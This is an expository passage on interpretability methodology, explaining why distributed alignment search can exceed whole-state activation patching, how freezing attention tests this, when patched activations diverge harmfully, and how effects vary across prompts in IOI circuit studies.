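To a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. For example, suppose the state changes by (1, 0) between prompts, and the output rises by 1 for each unit of either coordinate. Patching the whole state adds 1 to the output. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1), the direction in which the output rises fastest, adds 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction subtracts 0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because patching it also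 changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts.

If all prompt pairs share one direction that the output reads, and θ is the angle between it and the average change in the state, the largest possible effect is:

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°, which allows a ratio of up to about 3.3. Training that always rewards a larger effect pushes DAS towards this maximum.

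The researchers tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last word, just before the output, patching the whole state gives exactly the total effect. DAS is usually trained to make the donor's answer as probable as possible. Trained this way, its effect exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could exceed it. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When the researchers instead trained DAS to match the total effect, from the same starting points, its effect differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. The training target therefore explains most of the excess.

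Inside six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Part of the excess came from changes in attention. Let a be the direction in which a head's attention score for a token rises fastest, and Δ the difference between the donor's state and the original state at that token. To a first approximation, the changes in the score are:

whole state: a·Δ

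one direction d: (a·d)(d·Δ), which is at most ½(a·Δ + |a||Δ|)

Suppose a and Δ are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and 4. The head is then insensitive to the difference between the prompts, so patching the whole state leaves the score unchanged. Patching only along the direction halfway between a and Δ raises the score by 4, which would raise an attention weight of 0.05 to 0.74. The head would then copy much more from that token, even though the donor's state gives the same score as the original.

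To measure how much of an effect depends on attention, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patch with all later attention weights frozen at their values from the unpatched run. Freezing removed 58% of the total amount by which DAS effects exceeded whole-state effects, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. The table shows four locations in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of the total effect. The first three come from a review that calls a film "sweet" and says "I cherished it".

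| Patched location | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Last word, just before the output | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| "very" in another sentence, layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | 0.43 |

Freezing attention removes almost the entire excess at "cherished" but none at the last word, because the model computes its answer there directly from the patched state. Freezing also removes little at "very", even though the whole state there has no significant effect. The test therefore shows how an effect reaches the output, but not whether it is an artefact. Freezing attention would also remove real effects, such as those of S-inhibition heads on the name movers.

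For this reason, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose both freezing attention and comparing the learned direction with the whole state. Researchers should measure the effect of the whole state, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and report how far the learned direction's effect exceeds the larger result. If the whole state has no detectable effect, they shouldn't treat the learned direction's effect as evidence that the network uses that location.

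Testing the state with a second part of the sentence matters because some states have an effect only in combination, like A in the AND circuit. The check could still miss a location that has an effect only together with two or more others, and it doesn't identify the right direction. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% versus 123.6%), even though they had good independent evidence that the name movers read that direction.

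### Harmless and harmful divergence

An unnatural activation doesn't always invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues compared patched and natural activations for three methods: adding the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs, reconstructing activations from learned features, and a version of DAS. All three methods moved the activations away from their natural distribution, but Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

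Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. If a weight matrix W maps a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so v has no effect on anything computed from W's output. A patch that changes a value from 2 to 5 is also harmless if later layers depend only on the value's sign.

Whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change may alter an intermediate layer but have no effect on the final output, because its effects cancel later. Such a change wouldn't affect a measured PIE, but it could mislead someone who wanted to know what the intermediate layer computes.

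Harmful divergence activates routes that the network doesn't use on natural inputs. The output may still change as the researcher predicted, which makes a wrong explanation look right. The patch may also alter behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. Grant and colleagues demonstrate both possibilities with constructed examples, so their work doesn't show how common harmful divergence is in language models.

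Their remedy is an extra training penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, which keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, it reduced the divergence of DAS without lowering its accuracy. A version limited to the directions that affect behaviour also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. They describe the method as an initial step because it reduces all divergence without identifying which kind is harmful.

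The penalty only works for interventions with trainable parameters, so it can't fix ordinary patching of a head, where the two prompts determine the replacement. Even if the activations at the patched position were natural, the whole run might not be, because the rest of the network could still be processing different names.

### Variation across prompts and ablation methods

Even without harmful divergence, an average effect can describe individual prompts poorly. The name mover L10H0 is one of the 22 IOI heads whose PIE has a standard deviation larger than its mean. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report a mean of 0.821 for this head, with a 95% interval of ±0.065, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.05 over their 1,000 pairs. If the effects were roughly normally distributed, restoring the head would lower the logit difference on about a fifth of pairs, even though it raises it on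 average.

The narrow interval shows that the researchers measured the average precisely, not that the head behaves consistently. With 20 pairs and the same spread, the interval would be about ±0.46. More pairs would narrow the interval but leave the spread unchanged, so a study should report both.

Researchers should also calculate INT separately for each pair before finding its interval. L10H0 has intervals of ±0.065 for PIE and ±0.037 for NIE. If their errors were independent, the interval for INT would be about ±0.075. The actual interval is half as wide, ±0.037, because prompts that raise PIE tend to raise NIE too. For L11H2, the actual interval is ±0.005, while assuming independence would give about ±0.048.

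Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues (2024) and Méloux and colleagues (2026) for the finding that circuit evaluations vary strongly with the ablation method, the distribution of prompts and the sample of data. The choice of ablation method alone greatly changed the faithfulness score of the IOI circuit, so a study should state its ablation method with every faithfulness score.

Repeating an experiment with another replacement value helps only if the new experiment tests the same claim, so a name swap can't check an INT measured with pABC prompts. Researchers can better check it by pairing each factual prompt with several pABC prompts that use different unrelated names. If INT changes sign with the choice of names, it probably reflects those particular mixtures more than the repeated name. For cross-interactions, researchers can also compare matched activations with averages,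 as Vaidvanathan and colleagues did for the MLP layers in the greater-than task.
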